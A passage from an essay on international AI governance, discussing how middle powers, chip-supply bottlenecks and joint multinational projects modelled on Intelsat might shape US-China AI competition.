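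A large US lead could therefore help with a freeze, as long as China gave up hope of closing the gap and did not fear how the United States would use its lead. Amodei's entente strategy makes that fear hard to allay, and Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept inspectors from a coalition pursuing that strategy.

### What middle powers can do

Most countries will not lead in any area of AI and will have to choose whom to depend on. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have real technical skill and ties to both great powers. They can delay commitments until it is clear which side's technology will prevail, join each side on different issues, or help rival systems of rules work together. Tran thinks this last role could become more valuable because outsiders can't understand an AI model by inspecting it,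 so trust will depend on audits and certificates. A country that both rivals find credible could issue them.

One precedent for this is discouraging. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries, including India and Sweden, proposed that an international commission of scientists help monitor a nuclear test ban. The superpowers accepted the proposal as a basis for talks, but then signed a treaty that needed no commission. Singapore could act as a referee between the United States and China only if both countries wanted one.

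Countries that control something scarce have more power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. According to Reuters, the Dutch government licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018 but did not renew the licence after American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips, and South Korea makes most of the memory they need. All three are liberal democracies, and together they could set conditions on the United States as well as China, for example by asking for access to the strongest models. They have rarely tried, probably because they need American military protection.

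Countries without such a bottleneck can still avoid relying on one supplier. Open-weight models help, because nobody, including Washington and Beijing, can switch off a copy that a government has already downloaded. However, these models have weaker safeguards.

### A joint international project

The most ambitious proposals would replace competition between countries with a single project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a certain level of computing power.

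In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested a less drastic model based on Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in the technology and started with about 61% of the votes, but its share fell as other countries joined and used the network more. Allies accepted American leadership because they got a stake in the project and a say in its decisions. A similar AI project might let the United States keep control at first, while offering other countries a better option than building their own AI.

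The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 set up a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies. The second satellite network did no great harm, but a second superintelligence project would continue the race that the first was supposed to end, so membership matters much more for AI. A project limited to democracies would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out the country most able to compete with it.

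Including China would give it access to technology that the United States now tries to withhold, and the Chinese Communist Party could veto anything that threatened its rule. A single project would also put the most powerful AI in one place, which Forethought's work on coups gives good reason to fear. Shared control might reduce that danger, because neither government would want the other's leader to gain secret control of the system. American and Chinese staff would watch each other closely, and may do so better than staff from allied countries, who have less reason to check on each other.

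Neither government has shown any interest in such a project. A smaller project could start with work that gives nobody a military advantage, such as methods for detecting deception in models or for proving what a data centre is doing without revealing confidential information. Members would not have to trust one another's political systems, because each could test the methods itself before relying on them.
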